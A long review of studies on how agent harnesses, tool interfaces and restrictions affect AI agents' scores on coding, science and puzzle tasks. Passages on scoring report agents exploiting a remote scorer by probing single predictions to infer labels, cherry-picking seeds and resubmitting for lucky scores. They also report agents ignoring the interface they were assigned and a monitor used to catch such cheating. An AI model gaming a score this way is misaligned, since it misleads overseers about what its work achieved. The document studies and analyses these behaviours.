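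- ReAct, the standard loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools
- a planner-actor-rater design, in which one model plays three roles and the rater can send the work back
- a planner-then-executor design, in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out in a fresh prompt

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner-actor-rater design. This 28-point gap was the largest observed, and Opus was the strongest of the three Claude models tested, so Starace rejected the prediction that stronger models are less sensitive to the harness.

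The 28-point gap relies on an 84% score for Opus that leaves out runs stopped by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those runs count as failures, Opus scores 70% and the gap is 14 points. The fault occurred after the software had removed earlier web addresses from a long context, so the excluded runs may well have been on harder questions, which would make 28 points an overestimate.

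The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct therefore reflects differences in the tools as well as the control loop.

Comparing the two planning designs is cleaner because they shared the same tools. Based on Starace's counts, excluding the faulty runs, switching designs changed the score on the harder questions by 26 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1 for Claude Opus 4.7. On the easier questions, the changes were 25, 1 and 3 points. The weakest Claude model was by far the most sensitive to the design on both sets of questions, which is closer to the original prediction than to its rejection.

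On the harder questions, the same switch changed the other two models' scores by 4 points for GPT-5.5 and 11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Gemini was one of the two strongest models. Planning first and then executing was the best design for Gemini and the worst for Haiku. Sensitivity to the harness seems to depend on how well the design suits the model, as well as on the model's overall strength.

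Dan and colleagues' grid fits the prediction better, since Inkling was the weakest of the three models and varied the most across harnesses, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The evidence from these grids is mixed and gives no good reason to expect the effect of the harness to either disappear or grow with stronger models.

In Starace's study, the choice of model affected scores much more than the choice of harness, even though one model's scores differed by 28 points between harnesses. Averaged over the three harnesses, scores on the harder questions ranged from 32% for Haiku to 79% for GPT-5.5. Averaged over the models, they ranged from 57% with ReAct to 66% with the planner-actor-rater design. The ratio of harness to model variance is 0.11 if the faulty runs count as failures and 0.29 if we exclude them.

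### Swaps on scientific problems

None of these grids tests whether an agent can do research. *DeltaScience* (November 2026) comes closer, with 65 private tasks taken from academic and industrial projects. Tasks include computing the plasma boundary in a fusion reactor, designing a molecule and planning a chemical synthesis. An independent program scores each result from 0 to 100 and determines whether it would be scientifically acceptable.

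Eleven combinations of model and harness attempted each task five times, usually with a limit of several hours. Average scores ranged from 19.8 for Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro with the TRAE harness to 61.3 for GPT-6.2 Astra with Codex.

This range of 41.5 points can't be divided between model and harness. The team tested only 11 of the 80 possible combinations of ten models and eight harnesses, and HY4 was the only model that ran under two harnesses. No model ran under both Codex and another harness, so the 23-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra with Codex and HY4 with the harness DSH could come from the model, the harness or the pairing.

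The published variance split has the same limitation. It attributes 52.3% of the variance to the tasks, 15.9% to the combination of model and harness, and the rest to interaction and noise, but it can't separate the model's share of the 15.9% from the harness's. Estimating how model and harness interact requires at least two models that both ran under the same two harnesses, and the design has no such pair.

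It does allow four controlled swaps. The table gives the gain from each on three measures.

| Swap | Average score | Attempts passed | Tasks passed all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY4: from CodeBuddy to DSH | +11.0 | +9.2 | +6.2 |
| DSH: from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to HY4 | +6.0 | +6.5 | +6.2 |
| CodeBuddy: from HY4 Flash to HY4 | +5.1 | +5.3 | +3.1 |
| Codex: from GPT-6.2 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra | +5.2 | +9.5 | +12.3 |

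*DeltaScience* concludes from the first column that changing the harness has a larger effect than changing the model. That is correct for these swaps, but the models were close to each other. Two of the three swaps were within one model family, and in all three the two models scored within about six points of each other. Nobody replaced HY4 with GPT-6.2 Astra under the same harness, which would have been a harder test of whether a better model can match a better harness.

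The harness swap's lead over the model swaps is also less certain than it looks. Switching HY4's harness from CodeBuddy to DSH raised the score from 27.3 to 38.3, while switching the model from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to HY4 under DSH raised it from 32.3 to 38.3. Because both swaps end at the same score, their gains differ only by the five points between their starting scores. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol is about as large, and its 95% confidence interval extends down to zero.

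The other two columns matter more for reliability, and they show a different pattern. The largest gain in the share of tasks passed in all five attempts, the measure that best captures dependable research, came from a change of model. Moving from GPT-6.2 Sol to Astra raised that share from 36.9% to 49.2%, or from 24 tasks to 32, while the harness swap raised the number of tasks from three to seven. Part of the reason may be that HY4 fails most of these tasks under either harness, so a better harness has fewer occasional successes to make consistent.

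DSH helped HY4 on every type of task. The gain was 16.7 points on simulations and other computations, 12.7 on planning chemical syntheses, 9.2 on open-ended design and 7.2 on analyses with several stages. Some of the gain came from running out of time less often, but DSH still led by 8.6 points among attempts that finished.

The synthesis tasks are the most relevant to workbenches, because the agent has to use specialised chemistry tools that the task provides. HY4 scored zero on all 11 tasks with CodeBuddy and 12.7 with DSH. Qwen4-Max with the harness Qoder scored 41.8, higher than both GPT-6.2 models (34.5 and 36.4). According to the log analysis, Qwen4-Max with Qoder repeatedly used the tools to check its starting materials and reactions. We can't tell how much of this success is due to Qoder, since no other model used it and Qwen4-Max used no other harness.

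### Specialised agents against general ones

The larger leaderboards test more directly whether an agent built for one field beats a general one. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues launched the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in 2025 to compare agents on nine benchmarks and record their costs. It compares SWE-agent, a harness built for fixing software, with its own general-purpose harness on a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified.

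Models solved far more tasks with SWE-agent, the specialised harness, than with the general harness in the results that Zhang and colleagues cite. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the general harness, and GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort solved 46% and 12% respectively. The gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 percentage points.

The first two models were each tested with both harnesses. Both scored 34 points higher with the specialised harness, and the gap between them was 22 points under either one, so specialisation mattered more than the choice between these two models. Zhang and colleagues cite these models as examples of large gaps between harnesses, so the advantage may be smaller for others. The models are also from 2025, and a newer model might need less help from a specialised harness.

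Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for scientific research in *AstaBench*, a suite of 11 benchmarks with more than 2,400 problems. The tasks include finding relevant papers, reproducing published experiments, and carrying out a whole project and writing a report. The researchers tested 57 agents of 22 types. Nine of these types were designed for research, and the others included general agents that use the ReAct loop.

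Its most useful feature for this debate is a standard set of tools. The environment provides a notebook for running code and a search system for scientific papers, which can hide everything published after a chosen date. Without shared tools, an agent might win only because it can search a better collection of papers. The tools stay fixed while the agents vary, which is the reverse of the TSFLab experiment, where the agent stayed fixed.

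Some of the specialised agents handle only one kind of task, such as answering questions from the literature, so they can be compared fairly with general agents only on benchmarks for that task. Bragg and colleagues concluded in October 2025 that agents had made real progress on parts of the research process but remained far from solving research assistance as a whole. Models have improved quickly since then, so the study is better evidence about how to design a comparison than about what current agents can do.

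### Why the studies disagree

The ratio in the table below is the average variance across harnesses divided by the average variance across models. A ratio above 1 means that changing the harness moves scores more than changing the model does.

| Study | Tasks | Combinations tested | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Coding | 3 models × 3 harnesses | 7.8 |
| Dan and colleagues | Coding | 3 models × 3 harnesses | 0.22 |
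| Starace, harder questions | Question answering | 5 models × 3 harnesses | 0.11–0.29 |
| *MedicalHarness* | Clinical and office work | 5 models × 5 harnesses | 0.18–0.64 |
| *DeltaScience* | Scientific research | 11 of 80 combinations | Not possible to calculate |

The range of models tested explains much of the disagreement. The average scores of the best and worst models differ by 2 points in Zhang and colleagues' grid, 9 in Dan and colleagues' and 47 in Starace's. The range of harnesses matters too. The average scores of the best and worst harnesses differ by 10 points in Zhang and colleagues' grid, where the worst harness deliberately lacks basic error handling. They differ by only 3 points in Dan and colleagues' grid, where people use all three harnesses in practice.

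The two ratios that differ most in the table, 7.8 and 0.22, both come from coding, so ratios can differ this much without a change in the type of task. Task type does make a difference within *MedicalHarness*, where the same models and harnesses give a ratio of 0.18 on clinical calculations and 0.64 on searching a long history. Harnesses manage what goes into the model's context window, so it makes sense that they matter more when the relevant information doesn't fit.

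In each of the four complete grids, the same factor comes out ahead whether the interaction is credited to the model or to the harness. Averaged over its four kinds of task, *MedicalHarness* attributes 58% of the variance to the model, 12% to the harness and 12% to the interaction. Crediting the interaction to the harness doubles the harness's share, but the model still accounts for more than twice as much. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the harness is far ahead either way.

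Whether to change the model or the harness therefore depends on the available alternatives. A team that already uses one of the strongest models can switch only to close rivals, so it may gain more from improving the harness, as Zhang and colleagues found. A team with a much weaker model would probably gain more from replacing it. In Starace's study, Haiku scored no higher than 43% on the harder questions with any of the three harnesses, while GPT-5.5 scored at least 76% with each, counting faulty runs as failures.

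None of the complete grids adds or removes a workbench, so it's harder to say what these results imply for workbenches. The closest test is another switch in *MedicalHarness*, which left the task tools unchanged but hid them behind a search function. The models found the tools but called them incorrectly. As a result, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had calls rejected in 95 of 96 MedTool runs and used three times as many tokens, although its score stayed the same. GPT-OSS-120B lost 15 points on MedWeb.

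HY4's zeros on the chemistry tasks also suggest that a workbench can supply the right tools and still be of little use if the harness presents them in a form that the model handles badly. Anyone who builds a workbench for several agents should test it with each one, because a good result with one harness may not carry over to another.

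## Experiments on how much freedom to give the agent

A workbench can restrict an agent tightly or hardly at all. CamylaNet lets the agent change only the network, while autoresearch fixes the data and the scoring and leaves all the training code open. Adding or removing a whole workbench therefore doesn't show how narrow a workbench should be. Its builders can narrow three things separately:

- what the agent may change
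- how the workbench scores the results
- the order in which the agent must work

In experiments from 2026, limiting what the agent could change kept weak models from writing broken code but held back stronger ones. Making agents work in a fixed order seems to have hurt open-ended machine learning research, while a scripted step helped in puzzle games. More careful scoring helped where researchers examined it, although agents still found ways to exploit the score.

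### Fixed settings or free editing

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) used autoresearch to compare nine ways of improving the same small language model. Eight methods could change only 14 hyperparameters, which are settings that training doesn't learn, such as the number of layers and the learning rates, and only within ranges the researchers set. In the ninth, a language model could rewrite the whole training file. The researchers gave every method 24 hours of training time in five-minute trials and ran each with three random seeds.

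Three of the methods are classical optimisers that use no language model. TPE proposes settings that resemble those of its better trials, SMAC predicts scores with a random forest, and CMA-ES samples from a bell-shaped distribution that it moves towards settings that scored well. All methods started from a score of about 0.991, and lower is better.

| Method | May change | Best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
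|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | All training code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 14 settings | 0.9908 | 16% |
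| Qwen3.5-0.8B | All training code | 0.9910 | 19% |

Free editing helped only models that could write working code. It improved Qwen3.5-27B's result by 0.0090, almost two thirds of TPE's total gain over the starting point, but didn't help the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 87% to 94% of free-editing trials failed, mostly because the new code crashed, although the model did about as well as Qwen3.5-0.8B on the 14 settings.

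Ferreira and colleagues conclude that classical optimisers beat language models. This is clear for models limited to the 14 settings, where Qwen3.5-27B did worse than random choice. It is much less clear for free editing, because the gap of 0.0002 between TPE and Opus 4.6 is far smaller than the variation between seeds. Nobody ran Opus 4.6 alone on the 14 settings, so we can't tell how much free editing helped it. The models were also unusually limited to one reply per trial and no tools, whereas an agent with a normal coding harness could run TPE itself.

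The restricted Qwen3.5-27B had by far the fewest crashes and one of the worst scores. It changed so little between trials that it stayed close to the starting configuration, which fits in memory. With every setting scaled from 0 to 1, the average distance between its consecutive trials was 0.057, compared with 0.413 for TPE and 1.382 for random choice. A study that measured only completion rates would have ranked this agent first. Such rates should be used carefully as a measure of research, because an agent can achieve a high one by avoiding risky trials.

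Ferreira and colleagues also conclude that avoiding memory failures matters more than searching widely, but their results don't support this very well. SMAC ran out of memory in 36% of trials and still beat CMA-ES. Crashes also wasted little time, because a failed trial ended within 30 seconds and the next one could start. Judging by the trial counts and crash rates, every method limited to the 14 settings completed roughly 240 to 290 trials, whether it crashed 1% or 60% of the time. Where a method searched probably mattered more than how often it crashed. Crashes would matter more in a field where a failed run wastes hours of GPU time.

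The best result came from Centaur, a method that combines an optimiser with a language model. The optimiser, CMA-ES, proposes settings for every trial. On 30% of trials, the language model receives the proposal, the optimiser's internal state and the recent results, and may replace the proposal. Centaur scored 0.9739 with Opus 4.6 (lower is better). It scored 0.9744 with Qwen3.5-0.8B when the model was used on 10% of trials, although that figure comes from two runs and is the best of five ratios. When Qwen3.5-27B was used on 80% of trials, the score worsened to 0.9902. For tuning numerical settings, then, a tiny model did about as well as a frontier model in the same structure.

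### Who designs the search space

In that study, a program picked the 14 settings out of the training file, but people chose their ranges. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examined how much such choices matter compared with the search method. In code evolution, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, and the system uses promising ones as starting points for the next round. The study compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate code evolution system, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems. Random sampling asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling also shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran. Each method had $20 per problem for model fees.

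Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and random sampling did so on four. The exact ranking is uncertain because ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, but its added complexity brought no large general advantage. In other tests, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for data science competitions, in six of ten competitions, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation tasks.

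Reformulating the problem improved results much more than changing the search. In one of the nine problems, the goal is to find the smallest possible bound in an uncertainty inequality. The earlier record was 0.3523, and all the systems lowered it to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that it covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. With this version, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the one from search alone.

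Gideoni and colleagues infer that, with enough budget, all search methods probably reach the same ceiling, which is set by the formulation. The inequality fits that claim well, but the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions fits it less well. The three $20 methods found arrangements of 402 to 438 spheres, while the closed-source system AlphaEvolve had found 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so we can't tell whether a better search method was responsible.

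By contrast, search methods with the same 14 settings got very different results in the autoresearch comparison. One likely reason is that the models in code evolution write programs, which can include a numerical optimiser, while Ferreira and colleagues' language models had to pick every number themselves. The choice of search method may matter less once an agent can write its own search code.

The new formulation gave the systems more freedom, but they couldn't have made that change themselves, because people had decided what counted as a valid answer. The builders of a workbench also decide which answers are allowed, and a better model can't find the ones they have excluded. Builders can also help by putting expert knowledge in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve found the best published packing of 26 circles in all three runs with expert hints, and in one of three runs without them.

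### Structured tools or a general coding agent

In *Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization*, Vonderhorst, Ai and colleagues compared agents on 15 tasks in ParaView, a program that turns scientific data into images. Every agent attempted each task ten times. Two of the agents, ChatVis and ParaView-MCP, were built for ParaView. ChatVis works through scripts, and ParaView-MCP works through predefined tools. Each happened to use the same model as one of the general coding agents also tested.

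| Model | Agent | Score (0–100) | Runs without explicit errors | Input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | ChatVis | 37 | 45% | 8,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | Codex | 69 | 100% | 775,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ParaView-MCP | 30 | 51% | 147,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 66 | 96% | 346,000 |

This is nearly the opposite of the Camyla result. Here the general agents finished almost everything, and the specialised ones failed about half the time. Vonderhorst and colleagues warn that the agents differ in planning, tools and memory as well as in their interfaces, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of narrowness alone. The agents also differed in effort. Codex read about 95 times as much text as ChatVis, which suggests many more rounds of checking and repair. But Claude Code read only 2.4 times as much as ParaView-MCP, and its lead was just as large.

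They also describe the specialised agents as more stable, which is true of their token use but not of their quality. The two specialised agents' scores had standard deviations of 4.9 and 7.1 points across trials, compared with 1.9 and 3.9 for the coding agents. A specialised interface can evidently make an agent cheaper to run without making it more reliable.

A strong agent can still do well in a narrow space if the space contains a good solution. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let agents train models to avoid behaviours such as deception and flattery. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and could create training data but not new training methods. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the safety gap. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed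 72%. Both figures come from the automated audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising against, so the comparison favours its solution. In a separate test on a smaller model, limiting the training objective made more difference than limiting the data, so Sonnet 5 might have done better with more freedom.

### Tool protocols and command lines

An agent can use the same service through a list of specialised tools or through a command line. Tool lists usually follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which the service gives the model a description of each operation and its arguments. With a command line, the model types commands and relies largely on what it learned about them in training.

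*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, August 2026) compared two ways of giving an agent access to GitHub for a routine software job. The agent used either 44 MCP tools or the ordinary command-line program. It had to find an issue, apply a supplied patch, open a pull request and complete three other small steps.

The MCP and command-line interfaces were equally reliable. Three of 19 runs failed with each, and 25 of 29 succeeded with each in a set of repeats. Input token use showed no consistent difference either. In 13 comparisons with the same model and harness, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93.

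The harness had a much clearer effect on token use. When agents had only the command line, the typical successful run used about 15,000 tokens under the minimal harness Pi and 411,000 under Claude Code, though the Claude Code figure is based on two runs and the mix of models differed. Pi and a similar harness, Tau, do not support MCP and completed all eight of their runs in the main experiment. Alier Forment and colleagues also found that agents often ignored the interface they were supposed to use, so developers who want the benefits of a restricted interface have to enforce it.

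Shi, Pang and Li (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*. Their command line accepted exactly the same operations as the MCP tools, unlike an open shell, so only the form of the interface changed. Six models worked on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school-level science experiments.

Neither form was better overall. The command line scored higher in ten of the 18 combinations of model and environment, and MCP in eight. The largest difference was for Qwen3-14B, which solved 57% of the household tasks with the command line and 20% with MCP. On the shopping tasks, the same model scored 5 points higher with MCP. The median difference between the two forms was about 4 points, while the best and worst models were at least 26 points apart in every environment. On these tasks, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice between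 two equally narrow interfaces.

One restriction did help consistently. Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose an action first and then write it in the required form. If the form was wrong, the model could correct the wording but not switch to another action. Scores rose by 0.8 to 9.0 points in all six combinations of environment and interface. Without this restriction, an agent that makes a formatting mistake may abandon a good decision.

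### How to score the results

None of these studies compares fixed scoring with letting agents choose their own. The closest test is still the one that removed TSFLab's runner and found that agents then tuned on test scores. The newer studies mostly show that a fixed score can mislead if it is noisy or the agent can exploit it.

Gideoni and colleagues show the problem of noise in systems that design small harnesses for answering competition mathematics questions. These systems tried dozens of designs, tested each on a small set of questions and picked the best. The chosen designs scored more than 10 percentage points lower on new questions, and all of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Their high scores had been partly luck, which is also a concern with Camyla's wins. Retesting the top 20% of designs more thoroughly and comparing their full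 spread of results selected a design that did about as well as taking the most common of ten answers.

An agent may also exploit the score on purpose. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score measures how far a method moves the strong model from its weak teacher's performance (0) to the performance it would reach with correct labels (1). The agents reached 0.97 after five days and about $18,000, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods.

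The agents had no access to the correct labels. They sent predictions to a remote server, which returned a score, but they still found ways to cheat. Some changed a single prediction and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Others tried many random seeds and built on the luckiest. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours of work. When the team applied one of the agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was within the noise.

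Chen and colleagues closed several of these routes in a later project with Claude Opus 4.8. Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test examples. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, had to approve their code before training. The score was a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so it was zero if the agent failed to improve on any one of them. Using several benchmarks seems to have been worthwhile, because methods that an agent optimised on a single benchmark didn't generalise.

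A monitor that read the agents' records after the runs found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. No cheating attempt became a winning method. The rate covers only what the monitor caught, and it isn't comparable with the earlier project because the task and the model were different. Isolating the test data can't prevent agents from resubmitting for a lucky score, since that needs no access to the data, but scoring the best methods again on fresh data would.

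### Prescribing the order of work

Wen and colleagues also tried giving their agents a fixed workflow. The agents had to propose ideas, write a plan, write code, run a quick test, run the full training and analyse the results, in that order. This worked worse than having no prescribed workflow. An agent that doubted a central assumption still had to go on to full training, whereas an agent free to choose its own steps would first test the assumption with a small experiment.

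This is direct but limited evidence against a fixed order. It comes from development runs, and the researchers report no scores and say they haven't validated it at full scale.

The evidence on where agents should start is better. In one team of nine agents, each agent received a different broad research direction, while another team received none. The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score, while the agents without them mostly converged on a few similar ideas. Specific ideas were less useful than broad directions. In the development runs, giving agents a pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance led to much worse results, partly because agents spent computing time on plans that sounded good but didn't work.

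Chen and colleagues found no such benefit from human directions. They gave 30 runs a written idea from an experienced safety researcher, and these runs performed about the same as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving the five agents in a team different human ideas didn't help either. The ideas may have neither helped nor hurt because they were specific ideas rather than broad directions, and the agents could drop them after a fair try. All the agents also started from a shared survey of the literature, so they may have needed less direction.

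Chen and colleagues' agents followed a fixed loop. In each round, an agent read the survey and the leaderboard, ranked a few candidate methods, described its choice in a short paper, got its code approved, ran training for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents' best methods beat the human researchers' ideas on all seven problems for which people had proposed any, though the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. So a fixed loop doesn't always prevent good research. It may have done little harm here because training took only half an hour, so a bad idea wasted little time, but Chen and colleagues didn't test the same agents without the loop.

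They did remove other parts of the system on one problem, flattery. Without the forum where agents read each other's results, the agents closed 17.1% of the safety gap, compared with 23.3% for the complete system. Without the literature survey, they closed 20.7%, compared with 29.4%. Each condition had one run, and the complete system's two scores are six points apart, so these differences could be noise.

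Splitting a task into steps can look more helpful than it is. In the ParaView study, agents that clicked through the graphical interface scored between 11 and 18 out of 100 on whole tasks but passed 60% to 65% of the individual steps. Vonderhorst and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the agents' main weakness is planning, but every step started from a correct state, so mistakes couldn't carry over from earlier steps. With five steps per task and a 64% chance of passing each, an agent would get all five right only 11% of the time, even with a perfect plan.

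### Taking one decision away from the agent

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) made much smaller changes to the order of work. The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover. The score combines the levels completed with the number of actions used. One version of a general agent based on Codex had instructions to continue until it finished. A second version had instructions to stop and report whenever it was unsure. A script then reminded the agent of its goal and told it to continue, without any human reading the report.

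In a third version, the agent also could no longer reset the game, and the script did so whenever the game was over. According to the game's description, the agent was already supposed to reset after losing and otherwise avoid resets. The last column shows an agent that Rodionov had built specifically for these games. It organises its notes by level and attempt and has to keep a written account of the rules.

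| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Stops when unsure | Scripted resets as well | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

Scripted resets closed a third to three fifths of the gap between the second version and the specialised agent, without giving the agent any new information. With GPT-5.5, some of this gain may come from extra computation, because the cost more than doubled. With GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort, the score rose by 7 points while the cost rose by only 11%, which is better evidence that the restriction itself helped.

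The instruction to stop when unsure also helped on some other tasks. It raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes that were not used to choose it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical, timed command-line tasks, the changes ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points. Having the agent practise on seven tutorial mazes before the real one was less reliable. It lowered GPT-5.5's scores in all four comparisons and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's in three of four.

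Whether the specialised agent matters less with a stronger model depends on how one measures its advantage. Its lead over the second version falls from 18 points with the weakest configuration to 7 with the strongest. But the strongest configuration is only 9 points short of a perfect score without the specialised agent, which leaves little room for improvement. As a share of the points missing without it, the specialised agent's lead rises from 28% to 76%.

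## Evidence across generations of models

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models in the puzzle-game experiment, are too close in age to show whether gains from infrastructure last. Coding agents have a longer record because researchers have run versions of the SWE-bench benchmark with models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5.

### From a custom interface to a plain shell

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, argued that agents would benefit from interfaces designed for them, and introduced the term agent-computer interface. They had noticed that language models often struggled with an ordinary Linux shell. The shell has no simple command for changing a few lines in a file, and it returns nothing to show whether an edit worked. They therefore added a small set of commands designed for models:

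- Search commands return at most 50 results and ask for a narrower query if there are more.
- A file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time.
- An edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. If the edit would introduce a syntax error, the command discards it and the agent tries again.

The harness also shortens all but the last five results to one line each.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with this interface and 11.0% with only the shell. Without a worked example in the prompt, the shell-only agent solved 7.3%. Claude 3 Opus solved 13.0% with the same interface, so the interface made slightly more difference than the choice between two leading models of the time.

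Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Version of the interface | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No worked example | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Edits without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| Full history kept in the context | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
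| No edit command | 10.3% |

The edit command mattered most. Without it, the rest of the interface was no better than the plain shell. Showing search results one at a time, as text editors for people do, was worse than having no search commands, because the agent often went through every match and used up its budget. The smaller differences are uncertain, since a 3-point difference is only nine problems.

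The SWE-bench team later built *mini-swe-agent*, the shell-only harness in Dan and colleagues' experiment, to find out how much of this design newer models still needed. According to figures that Guo and colleagues collected, this harness of about 100 lines of Python solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 82.6% with GPT-5.5. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 11.0% for GPT-4 Turbo, because Verified is a different selection of problems from Lite and people removed the unclear ones. But the selection is very unlikely to explain such a large difference. Newer models can evidently do a lot with an interface that limited GPT-4 Turbo, as the Bitter Lesson predicts.

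SWE-bench now uses this harness to compare models on equal terms. DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks, does too, according to its page on Harbor. Such leaderboards measure progress in models well, but they can't measure what a better harness would add.

### Do harness gains shrink as models improve?

A June 2026 survey by Guo and colleagues seems to show that models have become more important and harnesses less so. With SWE-agent and some extra tools, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.0% to 73.2%. The gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring harnesses fell from 15.6 points for GPT-4o (23.2% to 38.8%) to 4.4 points for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 (73.2% to 77.6%), excluding Anthropic's own harness.

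The narrower spread mixes two models, with the 73.2% from Opus 4 and the other scores from Opus 4.5. Within each model, the gap between harnesses is 5.6 points for Opus 4 and 0.8 points for Opus 4.5. Even the 0.8-point gap is hard to interpret, because lowering Opus 4.5's reasoning effort to medium changed its score by 2.4 points under the same harness. The harnesses also differ between the old and new results. The lowest GPT-4o score comes from the original SWE-agent, which nobody seems to have run with Opus. Guo and colleagues warn that the scores come from mixed sources and aren't a controlled experiment.

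It is more informative to follow the same two harnesses across several models:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 17% |

Across these three models, the gain in points from the richer harness nearly halves, but the harness still removes about a fifth of the failures. As in the puzzle games, a score ceiling makes the gain in points shrink faster. The share of failures removed is probably the better measure for someone who wants a reliable agent, and by that measure the harness lost little of its value.

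*Beyond the Model* (2026) also compares different harnesses running the same model on this benchmark. Complex harnesses beat mini-SWE-agent by 9.6 and 13.6 points with weaker models and by less with stronger ones. These gains are also measured in points, so the ceiling affects them in the same way.

Harnesses still make a large difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where most scores in the survey are further from 100%. Depending on the harness, GPT-5 scored between 33.9% and 49.6%, a spread of 15.7 points, and the later GPT-5.3 Codex scored between 64.7% and 78.4%, or 13.7 points. The spread for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 20.8 points. These ranges probably exaggerate what an ordinary team could gain, because people tune their harnesses for the leaderboard and a range tends to grow with the number of entries. Model upgrades had the larger effect. Under OpenAI's Codex harness, going from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5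 raised the score from 49.6% to 82.2%.

An agent can also score highly and still have room to improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing SWE-bench Verified patches written by recent agents. A better harness might improve those patches without changing the score.

### A strong model in the wrong harness

CORE-Bench provides the clearest case of a newer model gaining more from a change of harness, and it is closer to research than the coding benchmarks are. Given the code and data of a published paper, the agent must get the code running and answer questions about the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team in December 2025, reports that replacing the team's own harness, CORE-Agent, almost doubled one model's score.

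| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

For a team starting with Opus 4.1 and CORE-Agent, changing only the model or only the harness would have lowered the score by 9 points, while changing both would have raised it by 27. That gain comes almost entirely from the interaction between the model and the harness.

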